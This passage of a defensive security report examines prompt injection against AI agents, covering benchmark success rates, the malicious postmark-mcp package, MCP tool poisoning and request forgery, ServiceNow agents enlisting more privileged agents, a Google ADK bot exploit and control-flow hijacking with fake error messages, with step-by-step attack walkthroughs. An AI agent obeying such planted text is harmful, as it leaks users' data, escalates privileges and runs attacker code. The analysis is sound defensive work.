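Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8, in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios, so the improvement is large. Greater capability alone does not explain the improvement, because attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5, which is better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, and in only 9 against Sonnet 5.

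The zero in the last row is encouraging but not conclusive. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet, a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce zero failures about one time in twenty. Anthropic also says these attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model, which is not the same as tuning them against auto mode.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It adds that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users themselves less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

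OpenAI updated its safety results for GPT-6 Sol in October. The model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). This implies that nearly 3 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded.

The figures for Google's newest models come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, the two lowest rates. The highest was 94.3 per cent, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download and run Nemotron, but a company that runs it has to add its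 own safeguards.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with companies it ranks. Anthropic uses its Shade tool, and Nvidia helped develop twelve new tests for the tracker.

### Figures that cannot be compared

The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon are probably not comparable, even though both tests allowed 15 attacks. The tracker places Anthropic's models behind both Gemini models, which means Anthropic's models scored above 2.5 per cent there. The tracker and Anthropic's card therefore probably differ in their attacks, settings or the models they cover.

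OpenAI's 97.13 per cent does not belong in the same ranking either, because a percentage alone leaves out the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because both faced the same attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and rivals' models through public services that may have had them. Such safeguards should have helped the rivals, so they cannot explain Opus 5's lead. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models on this benchmark, because contestants had developed the attacks partly against Gemini.

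Even Anthropic's own rows come from different kinds of test. Shade had practised on earlier models before it attacked Opus 5 in the coding test, but in the computer-use test it practised on the test cases themselves. In February, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. These two numbers alone don't show whether the model became weaker or the test became harder.

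In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario without PromptGuard, and 23.8 per cent succeeded in the same scenario with it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. The success rate per submission depends on the contestants' skill and persistence, which varied, as well as on the strength of the defence.

### What happens over many attempts

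If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, an attacker who makes $k = 100$ attempts has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts on each would break about 63 per cent of the scenarios. It could also mean that attempts always succeed in 1 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case 100 attempts would still break only 1 per cent. When vulnerability varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many will be broken.

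Opus 5's computer-use results are close to the second pattern. With safeguards off, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5 per cent of the 200 attempts worked. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, attackers would have broken about nine scenarios.

The older Opus 4.5 shows the same effect less sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38 per cent for ten and over 99 per cent for 100.

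An attacker who sees each failure can improve the next attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacker used against Data Sentinel, for example, scored poorly at first and then improved quickly. Outside a laboratory, repeated failures may also alert the defender, who can block the source or change the filter.

An attacker can spread many attempts across different victims. Anthropic notes that a single text planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page. If the text works on a particular model, it may affect many of that model's users at once.

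### What a low success rate justifies

Developers who want to deploy agents more widely can point to the trend and to the unusual advantages that testers give their attackers. Anthropic notes in its card that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system and risk detection if they keep trying. In its NIST submission, Anthropic adds that phishing and ransomware still pay most criminals better than attacks on agents. It also describes releasing its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers first, then adding safeguards before offering it to all paying users. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim, but the clean result it relies on covers 129 scenarios with auto mode on.

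The same companies acknowledge reasons not to rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic states in its submission that an agent has "no reliable way" to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. Auto mode still depends on this kind of judgement, because its probes and its classifier also have to decide whether something looks dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two layers independently. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, although they did not test auto mode.

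An average also hides where the model is weak. An attacker can target the one vulnerable computer-use scenario and ignore the other 13. Criminals will have more reason to look for such weaknesses as agents gain access to more money and data, so the small number of attacks today is weak evidence about later years.

Separating the number of successful attacks from the damage each one can do makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Suppose hostile pages reach 100,000 hotel bookings and 0.2 per cent of the attacks work, so the booking agent makes about 200 wrong payments. With a cap of 200 euros per booking, the loss is at most 40,000 euros, which an operator might accept and insure against. Without the cap, a single successful attack could empty a company's account.

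Better training and filters reduce the number of compromised bookings below 200, which is a sound reason to offer the agent to more people. The cap still has to stay, because it limits losses even if the benchmark figure of 0.2 per cent is wrong. If all 100,000 bookings were compromised, the operator would lose at most 20 million euros.

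## The postmark-mcp package and other tools supplied by third parties

A model that resists every planted instruction can still leak data if the code of one of its tools is malicious, because that code is not part of the model's input. Many of the tools that agents use come from strangers, who publish them as Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools to any agent that supports the protocol. Despite the name, people usually install these servers on their own computers, as Willison explains in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025).

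### What an agent takes from an MCP server

When an agent connects to a server, the agent's harness requests descriptions of the server's tools and adds them to the model's context. If the agent calls a tool, the server runs it and returns a result, which the harness adds to the context too. Anyone who installs a server locally also runs the server's code on their own machine.

A tool description can contain planted instructions. The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), because the text reaches the model before the agent has called any tool. Other researchers call it tool poisoning. Suppose the user adds a weather tool to the travel agent, and the tool's description contains an instruction to include the user's passport number in every hotel search. The agent may comply even if it never calls the weather tool. All the descriptions share one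 context, so text from one server can change how the agent uses another server's tools.

AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* reports results from MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable of the 20 agents tested. Developers have since replaced these models, and the rate for current ones may be very different.

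Malicious code in a tool can do harm even if the model behaves correctly. *MCP Tools*, an analysis by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, distinguishes servers by where they run. A local server executes code on the user's machine, so it puts the whole system at greater risk. The main concern with a remote server is the data it can reach.

### An update that copied every email

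Postmark, an email delivery service, maintains an MCP server that lets agents send email. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company published a copy of that server under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Paubox, Postmark said that the package was not its own and that its services were unaffected.

According to Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied emails to an address the developer controlled. If a user asked an agent to email an invoice, the agent called the tool with the client's address and the text. The client received the invoice, and the tool appeared to the agent to work normally.

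Koi found the line in the package's own code, so it was not a prompt injection, and a filter on the model's input could not have detected it. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* instead describes the line as an instruction to agents to add the copy.

Koi's researchers examined the package's code after the company's monitoring software flagged a change in its behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates their report to 25 September, eight days after the update. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already on people's machines kept sending the emails.

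Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says the developer published the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. Koi instead describes a tool that earned trust for months before it turned malicious. If Cybersecurity Help's dates are right, all the clean versions came out within about two days, and a long list of earlier versions is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

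Nobody has established how many users the update affected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use, and arrived at 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports just over 1,643 downloads in total. The two download counts are compatible if the package was little more than a week old, but both may include downloads by automated mirrors and security scanners as well as by users.

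### Why approval at installation gave no protection later

People who approve a tool can judge only its current version. If their settings name a package without specifying a version, a later installation can bring in a newer one without their approval. Koi says only the one line changed in version 1.0.16, so even a user who reread the tool's description would have had no reason to object.

A user can pin a local package by naming an exact version and storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the package's contents. If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code, but someone who first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version.

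The user of a remotely hosted tool has no file to pin, and the operator can replace the code at any time or change its behaviour for only one customer. A harness can store a hash of the tool descriptions and ask for new approval when they change. This would catch what Beretta and colleagues call a "rug-pull" redefinition, in which an operator rewrites a tool that the user has already approved, but not code changes that leave the description the same. If postmark-mcp had run only on the developer's own server, he could have started copying emails for every user at once, and Koi would have had no published package to inspect.

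Some of this flexibility is deliberate. Embrace The Red's *MCP* identifies discovering tools at run time as the protocol's main difference from earlier ways of connecting software. This lets an operator add a function without users having to reinstall anything. A rule that froze all tools would prevent this.

Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagree about whether requiring a user's approval is enough protection. OX reported in April 2026 that MCP's official code would run whatever command a configuration supplied for starting a local server, even if no server then started. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic answered that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration. OX replied that thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix the problem. *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘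 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否* (三木, 2026) reports that OX wanted the official code to accept only commands on an allowlist, which would protect every project built on it.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable when the person who writes the configuration owns the machine, since the configuration is meant to start a program. It is much weaker when an online service lets its customers supply the command, because they can then take control of someone else's machine. OX says it ran commands this way on six companies' live services.

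### Requests that reach internal services

Well-meaning developers also publish dangerous tools. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's finding that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed the same type of flaw in an MCP server.

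The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a tool requests a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. The tool often runs inside a company's network, where it can reach machines that outsiders can't, including services that hand out credentials. An attacker who influences the agent's choice of address can therefore reach those machines through the tool. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its permission to write files.

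Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other services, followed redirects without checking the destination. A redirect is an instruction to fetch a different address, and a crafted path could make the service the toolbox contacted reply with one, even though the toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. It includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation as of 31 July.

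Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, an attacker's domain name points to a harmless public address when the software checks it and to an internal one when the software connects. A tool therefore has to check the address as it connects, and again after every redirect.

A JPMorgan server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched web pages. One checked each domain against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

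The severity ratings vary widely. Google rated its flaw 8.0 out of 10 under version 4 of the standard scoring system. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), which copies data from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the same flaw 6.1 under version 3. Mohiuddin describes JPMorgan's as medium, and Infobae reports a rating of 2.7 for another of his findings, at the security company Rapid7. SC Media reports that other researchers found the same type of flaw, rated 9.1, in the MCP server of Grafana, a monitoring product.

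Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, unrelated teams would all make this mistake, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that the mistake is easy to make, but web developers made it long before MCP existed, and Mohiuddin was looking for it. To show that MCP makes the mistake more common, he would need to know how many servers he examined and how often ordinary web software has the same flaw.

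### A new attack or ordinary prompt injection

Mohiuddin calls the wider problem protocol pivoting. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches capabilities that only another protocol offers. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives an example. Planted text leads an agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then uses A2A to delegate a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and negotiates with an outside company in its name.

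Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack begins, since the draft's example starts with an injected instruction. The last step is request forgery, which already has a name and known remedies. The middle step, where a request gains trust as it passes from one protocol to another, might justify a new term.

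The evidence for that step is thin. The draft leaves movement between protocols for further analysis, and the author had tested his scanner only on servers built for the purpose. According to the Russian article, he demonstrated attacks through chains of agents on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan and others. However, Google's record describes an attack that needs only one crafted parameter, and it mentions no second agent. By the test that Yang and colleagues propose, Google's flaw is inherited, because disconnecting the other agents would not remove it.

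The label makes little difference to the fix, because Google's address checks work whether the address came from a web page, another agent or a malicious user. If a company did suffer the full chain, it would also need to stop the second agent from inheriting the first one's trust, which no check inside an MCP tool can do.

### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | The postmark-mcp update | A description rewritten after approval | The redirect flaw in MCP Toolbox |
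|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed directory | Yes, if reviewers verified the publisher or read each update | Only if reviewers check again after each change | Probably not |
| Version pinning | Yes, for users already on a clean version | Yes for a local tool, no for a remote one | No, and it can delay the fix |
| Renewed approval after a change | Only if it covers code and someone reads the code | Yes, if the user reads the new text | No |
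| Isolation of each server | No | No | Yes, if network rules block other internal addresses |
| Checks by the tool itself | No, because the tool was malicious | Partly, if other tools refuse harmful arguments | Yes |

Isolating postmark-mcp in its own container, with access only to Postmark, would have protected the user's files but not the emails the package sent. The package had to contact Postmark to do its job, and it stole emails by adding an extra recipient to legitimate messages sent through Postmark. A mail gateway could have stopped this by comparing the final list of recipients with the list the agent had supplied. Asking the user to confirm each email would have failed if the harness showed only the agent's list, because the package added the extra address afterwards.

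Containers don't keep a poisoned description away from the model either, because the harness reads the description from the container into the shared context. They are a suitable defense against request forgery, provided that all the relevant code runs inside them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes a case where some of it didn't, in ToolHive, a product that puts every MCP server in a container. ToolHive's own code for setting up authentication ran outside the containers and requested addresses supplied by a remote server without checking whether they were internal.

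Pinning versions conflicts with updating promptly. A company that waited two weeks before accepting any new version would have avoided postmark-mcp 1.0.16, because Koi published its warning within eight days. But it would also have run the flawed MCP Toolbox for two weeks after Google released a fix. It could reduce this conflict by exempting security fixes from the wait, as long as someone checks that each fix comes from the real publisher.

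A tool's checks also have to cover what its arguments can make it do. *CVE-2026-65056* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a web research tool that checked only whether an address used a permitted protocol. The tool would therefore open internal pages, including ones with credentials, and return their contents to the model. Mohiuddin's draft recommends also applying network limits outside the tool, so that one missed check is not enough for an attack to succeed.

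### Curated tools and an open ecosystem

From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents that use its Workspace office products to connect through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line program, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). These servers check each request against the organisation's permissions and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email. Google already runs the mail service, so an agent that uses its server doesn't have to trust another company with the messages. Such a rule would make it much harder for an impostor like postmark-mcp to operate.

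Tools in a curated directory can still have vulnerabilities. In *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three, one of them rated 10.0. That is a low proportion, though an automated review can miss flaws. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers still have problems he has reported. A directory can keep out impostors by confirming who published a tool, but it has to inspect the code to find an honest publisher's mistakes.

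An open ecosystem lets developers use tools that others have built. Samuel Colvin, who runs the Python library Pydantic and helps maintain MCP's Python components, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, 2025) that developers previously had to build all their tools from scratch for each agent. If every tool needed approval from a large company, a small hotel chain might wait months to offer its booking search to agents, or not try at all. Google's arrangement also puts one company in charge of access to its customers' data, and Google plans to start billing linked to usage quotas in April 2027.

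Openness also helps people find bad tools. Koi could examine postmark-mcp because npm distributed the package to anyone, and Google's public code let outsiders see the flaw and the fix. A directory can keep this advantage if it accepts tools from anyone, verifies the publisher's identity, and shows what changed in each version. It would still need paid reviewers or good software to read those changes, since few users will.

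The strictest review makes most sense for tools that send mail, move money or read private files. The travel agent could take its weather tool from an open registry while the booking agent uses only a vetted payment tool. This division protects the user only if the harness keeps the weather tool's description out of the booking agent's context.

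## How ServiceNow agents could be made to enlist more privileged agents

The way AI agents call on one another can expose a company even if it has vetted every tool they use. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product includes ready-made AI agents that read, sort and update tickets. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, reported that someone with almost no access could write a ticket that led one of these agents to enlist a more powerful one.

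Costello calls this form of indirect prompt injection "second-order prompt injection." The attacker stores text in a record and waits for someone with more access to ask an agent to read it. That agent then passes the harmful action to another agent.

### How one agent finds another

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. An engine runs the task and delegates parts of it, and an orchestrator searches for the agent best suited to each part. According to AppOmni, most users and many administrators don't know these two components exist.

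One agent can enlist another if the language model supports discovery, both agents belong to the same team, and the second agent is set to "discoverable". All three conditions hold by default. When an administrator publishes several agents to the same chat channel, the software puts them in one team and makes them discoverable. AppOmni says the default model is ServiceNow's own Now LLM, while ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists Azure OpenAI, but both support discovery.

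ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains that, by default, an agent also takes on the roles of whoever invoked it. The same agent can therefore read far more for an administrator than for a new employee. This is sensible for ordinary requests, because people get nothing from the agent that they couldn't look up themselves. But if an agent invoked by an administrator obeys text that someone else wrote, it uses the administrator's roles on the writer's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy.

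### The ticket test

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incident tickets by reading and summarising them. The other can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He also created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack then had four steps:

1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket containing instructions to copy in the text of a second ticket, which this user had no right to read.
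2. The administrator had the categorising agent process the new ticket.
3. That agent could not change records, so the orchestrator found the record-management agent on the same team.
4. The record-management agent used the administrator's roles to read the second ticket and write its text into the first, where the low-privileged user could see it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the attack. The access checks did not stop it either, because the administrator had the right to read and edit both tickets.

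Costello documents the copying in detail. He also reports that more complex prompts led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and that he could email record contents out where outgoing mail was enabled, but he publishes no set-up or logs for either. He concludes that the possible damage depends on which tools the team's agents can use, and this follows from the design. He told The Hacker News that companies that have not examined their settings are "likely already at risk", but he names no victims.

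The report omits the number of attempts the attack took, so the attack's reliability is unknown. It also describes no run without the second agent, which is the comparison needed to apply Yang and colleagues' categories. If the administrator had asked the record-management agent to summarise the hostile ticket, one agent might have been enough. Discovery matters because it made an administrator vulnerable even though they had chosen an agent that could only read.

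### When a default setting is a vulnerability

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that it had designed the agents to behave this way, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and attributed it to the default options.

ServiceNow treated another finding from AppOmni's research as a vulnerability. Particle News' *ServiceNow discloses and patches critical AI platform flaw allowing user impersonation* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow deployed a fix to most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, and CyberScoop reports that it also sent patches to partners and to customers who host the software themselves. Customers on those ServiceNow-hosted systems didn't have to do anything, whereas a change to the documentation protects only customers who read it and change their settings.

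There is a case for ServiceNow's position. Customers can change all the settings involved, every permission check worked as designed, and many customers want agents that cooperate. A vulnerability register that listed every risky option would be too long to be useful. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told OX Security that users are responsible for approving the commands in their MCP configurations.

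The case against grouping agents by default is that it let the low-privileged user read the second ticket, even though the customer's access rules barred it. The customer had not chosen to group the agents and might not have known they were grouped, and only ServiceNow could change the default for everyone. This case is supported by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless someone has granted it.

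A reasonable test is whether a customer who sets access rules correctly and leaves the other settings at their defaults can rely on those rules. Automatic grouping and discovery count against Now Assist here. But Costello says the attack also needed tools that run without human approval, and he doesn't say whether the record-management agent's tools run that way by default. If an administrator has to choose that setting, the customer shares responsibility. A customer who turned on the override that makes supervised tools run without approval would bear more of it, because ServiceNow leaves that override off by default.

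ServiceNow has tightened some related settings. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that administrators must now specify who may use an agent before they can save it. New installations deny access to agents unless a rule permits it, but existing customers must opt in to this change. Neither change would have stopped the ticket test, because the agents were invoked by an administrator who had permission to use them.

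Researchers at Unit 42 found a default similar to ServiceNow's in Google's Vertex AI platform, which gave excessive permissions to the service account behind an agent they had deployed.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem. Costello's report promotes AgentGuard, an AppOmni product that monitors Now Assist agents, and SecurityBrief UK quotes an industry analyst who calls the product "vital" for ServiceNow customers. The ticket test is still credible, because ServiceNow's own documentation confirms that agents inherit the roles of the person who invokes them. Most of Costello's recommended remedies are settings that customers already have, but his advice to monitor agents continuously deserves more caution because he publishes no figures on how many attacks AgentGuard detects or how often it raises false alarms.

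Customers need a way to detect such attacks. ServiceNow's reference page lists an automatic "kill switch", but it is triggered when an agent runs repeatedly on at least 25 records, so an attack that copies one ticket would not trigger it. Even when triggered, it only warns by default.

### A public bot that could start a privileged one

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a software library for building agents. Its Python version has a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, where Google used agents to help the maintainers. Anyone could submit problem reports (called issues) or propose code changes, and some of the agents read these submissions and commented on them. Other agents had more power and started only when a trusted person posted a command in a comment.

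*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could use the public agents to reach the privileged one. The public agents posted through an account called adk-bot, which had collaborator rights in the repository. An outsider could plant text that led a public agent to include the command in its comment. The software that guarded the privileged agent checked only which account had posted the command, and it accepted adk-bot. RBC-Ukraine attributes the flaw to having two classes of agent with different levels of access inside one trust boundary.

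Lisichkin tested the first version of the attack in a replica of Google's set-up. The model ignored his planted text until he presented the command as a step required by the project's contribution rules. The privileged agent's credential let him edit other people's comments and submit reviews. He used it to make it look as if a maintainer had requested an automated review of a proposed change and the change had passed. A person still had to merge the change into the code.

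Google then added new workflows in which one agent analysed incoming issues and another wrote code to fix them. The developers limited the second agent to two command-line programs, but one of these can start other programs, and the agent's file-writing tools had no such limit. Pillar showed that an outsider who opened an issue could run code on the machine hosting the job and take adk-bot's access token. The machine also held a Google Cloud credential.

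The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) notes that the public evidence does not establish whether the token could change the main code directly. It reports no attack by anyone but the researchers and no compromised release of the kit.

| | Now Assist | Google's ADK repository |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An account that can open tickets | Any GitHub account |
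| What starts the second agent | The orchestrator selects it from the team | A command in the first agent's comment |
| Whose authority it uses | The administrator's | The project's own credentials |
| What a person must do first | Ask an agent to process the ticket | Nothing |
| The company's response | Clearer documentation | Google deleted three workflows |

A patch dated 9 June 2026 removed the workflows, which, according to the removal notice, had processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. Google confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed the problem.

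Google rated the danger lower than Pillar did. It credited Pillar for the first report and tightened the repository's settings, but paid no reward because an attacker would still have had to trick a maintainer into merging the malicious change. In response to the second report, Google argued that new code goes through another internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. It also said that the cloud credential belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. Google had not made a final decision on a reward for the second report when Lisichkin published in August.

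Google's argument is persuasive about the released software, because the bots' changes had to go through a person before reaching the code that developers install. It applies less to the stolen token, which an attacker could have used to act as adk-bot within whatever limits the token had. Lisichkin says public data cannot confirm those limits.

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Nine months earlier, AppOmni had described the same kind of attack in a product already on sale, although Costello staged that attack himself. So Pillar's claim depends on what counts as production, especially since Lisichkin ran the first of his two attacks in a replica.

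### Keeping agents apart

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task. If the record-management agent had been on another team, the orchestrator could not have selected it in the ticket test. But some jobs, such as reading complaints and updating customer records, require a team with an agent that can write, so an attacker could still misuse that agent through a planted instruction. Administrators also have to check the teams each time they publish an agent, because the software groups agents automatically.

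Turning discovery off by default would also protect customers who never review their agent teams. They would lose some cooperation between agents until they turned discovery on where they needed it. The change might also stop chat assistants from offering some agents to employees, because ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* also uses "discoverable" for agents that a chat assistant can offer. To avoid this, ServiceNow may need separate settings for discovery by people and by agents before it changes the default.

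Giving each agent a separate identity suits the Google case best. If the public agent had posted from an account without collaborator rights, the check would have rejected its command. Pillar recommends separate accounts with narrow permissions and an approval signal that untrusted text cannot produce. Google advises developers who use the kit to give each agent its own service account and have it sign every change it makes. A signature would identify the agent that posted a command, but an agent acting on planted text could still produce a valid signature, so the system must also limit what each agent may start.

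In Now Assist, an administrator can run an agent under a dedicated identity called an "AI user". ServiceNow notes that this identity may have more access than the person making the request, which would increase the danger. The alternative is role masking, which, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, limits an agent to roles that the user holds and that are also on an approved list. A record-management agent without the administrator role on its list could not make an attacker an administrator, but it could probably still copy the ticket, because its job is to read and update tickets.

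The handoff between the agents is a better place to stop the copying. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, each component checks access against the identity that the previous component ran under. If this also applies to agents found through discovery, the administrator could run the categorising agent under an identity that isn't allowed to call the record-management agent. The handoff would then fail even if the first agent followed the planted text.

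### Asking a person first

In supervised execution, an agent's tool waits for a person to approve its action. Costello says attacks like his succeed only when tools run without this approval, and he recommends requiring it for any tool that changes records or sends email. Chen gives similar advice for sensitive actions. An administrator who had asked only for a ticket's category would have good reason to refuse a request to copy another ticket's text into that ticket. But a prompt that said only "update ticket" would look routine, so the approval prompt has to show the text and where it came from.

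Such prompts become less useful as their number grows and users stop reading them. Anthropic expects this consent fatigue to get worse when several sub-agents work in parallel.

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let actions run without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that these users still supervise the agent, but at a different point in the work. That may be true of programmers, who can see code going wrong and undo it. The figures don't measure whether users would notice a planted instruction. Interrupting the agent would also be too late if the attacker had already read the ticket.

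Anthropic proposes several measures to supplement the approval of each action, the first of which is plan review. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent studies the code without changing anything, then presents a plan for the user to approve. A plan to categorise a ticket would contain no step for editing another record, so a harness that refused unplanned steps would block the copying. But if the agent reads the hostile ticket while planning, the attacker's step may appear in the plan as a normal part of the job. Plan review is safest when the user approves the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. The plan also has to be short enough for people to read.

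Agents can also pause before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a production database or sending a message to a large distribution list. Trained behaviour, a separate classifier or a warning in a tool's description can trigger the pause, but Anthropic considers none of these fully reliable. Copying text into a ticket might not trigger a pause, because an administrator can reverse the edit in seconds, even though the disclosure is permanent once the attacker has read the text. A fixed rule would catch this case if it required approval whenever an agent copied restricted data to a place where people with less access could read it.

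Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4 per cent of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest. Asking helps with ambiguous requests, but a planted instruction may be convincing enough that the model sees no reason to ask.

Anthropic would keep individual approval where it is still useful. In Now Assist, an administrator could let agents read and categorise tickets without approval, but require it each time an agent uses a tool that changes records, assigns roles or sends email. Someone who had agents categorise 200 tickets in a day would then see a prompt only when an agent tried to use one of those tools.

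## Experiments on agents that obey other agents

Costello's ServiceNow test does not show how often such an attack would work. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured this in a laboratory by repeating one attack many times on three open-source frameworks, which are software kits for building systems of several agents. In their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, a planted text changes the control flow, the order in which the agents act.

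### A false error report

An orchestrator reads the last agent's output to decide which agent to call next. Triedman and colleagues divide this output into data, such as the text of a document, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Both reach the orchestrator as text, so an attacker who writes a document can make its contents look like an error message.

Suppose a user asks to see what is in a file that came with an email. The attack takes five steps:

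1. The orchestrator asks a file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file contains a program and a false error message, which claims that the only way to see the contents is to run the file.
3. The file-reading agent returns this text as its result.
4. The orchestrator takes the message for a real obstacle and asks a code-running agent to run the file.
5. The program connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker control of the user's.

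The attacker controls the file but none of the agents, and the file-reading agent accurately reports what it found. The user's request needed only the file-reading agent. Triedman and colleagues describe the attack as a confused deputy problem, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a trusted agent's report.

They write a hijacked run as a sequence of actions:

$$A_1^{\alpha} \to \dots \to A_n^{\sigma(d')} \to \text{attack trace}$$

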